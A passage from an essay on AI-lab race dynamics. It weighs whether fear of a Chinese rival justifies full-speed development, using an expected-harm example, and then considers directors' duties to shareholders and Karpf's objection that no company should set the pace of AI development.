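The objection about China is partly about who else might win the race. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such fears could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also notes that governments can sometimes stop a race to the bottom through regulation, but that this is hard across borders.

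Suppose the two labs in the 13% example are American, and a Chinese developer has a 5% chance of beating both if they go at full speed. The Chinese system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a Chinese victory without one would be half as bad as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as 100, the expected harm is about 15.4.

If both American labs slow down and cut the risk from their own systems to 8%, the expected harm falls as long as the Chinese developer's chance of winning stays below about 14%. For someone who thinks any Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, the limit is about 10%, which is still twice the original chance.

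So fear of China is a reason for the American labs to limit how far they slow down, but not a reason to go as fast as they can. They should slow down less if doing so would improve safety less, and could slow down more if Chinese developers responded by slowing down too. The case for a leader slowing down alone is weaker, because in the example it also depends on how its American rival responds.

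### Duties to shareholders

A company's directors also have a duty to the people who fund it. OpenAI's Charter put this duty second by stating that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI also capped shareholders' returns so that it wouldn't be tempted to take catastrophic risks for unlimited profit, as *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains. It has since restructured into a for-profit company and removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

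But a duty to shareholders only requires pursuing their interests by acceptable means. It wouldn't entitle a lab to impose a serious risk of catastrophe on people who aren't shareholders, just as it doesn't entitle a chemical company to poison a river. A catastrophe would also harm the shareholders themselves.

Deciding whether to delay a model is harder when the danger is uncertain but the lost revenue is certain. Directors have more freedom to delay in these cases if investors knew when they bought shares that the company might do so. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and it could describe in the sale documents when it would delay a model, so that investors who dislike the policy can pay less or decide not to buy.

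### Who should set the pace

Karpf argues that no company should decide how fast AI develops. He says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a lab would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the lab's staff earn, he expects them to end up applying for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

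OpenAI similarly said in a June statement that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

This is a strong argument against letting labs write the rules for everyone, or relying on evaluators whom the labs choose and could dismiss, but a poor one against a lab slowing its own work. The companies didn't ask the public before choosing to go at full speed, either. Until there is a law, a lab has to choose some speed, and a slower one at least gives legislators more time to overrule the lab's choice.

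Karpf's objection has more force against private agreements between labs. If four chief executives agree on a maximum speed, they also decide for everyone else how soon new medicines arrive and how much danger to accept. Labs could partly answer the objection by publishing the terms and asking for a government's approval before an agreement takes effect. They could also let a public body choose and pay the evaluators who check compliance.
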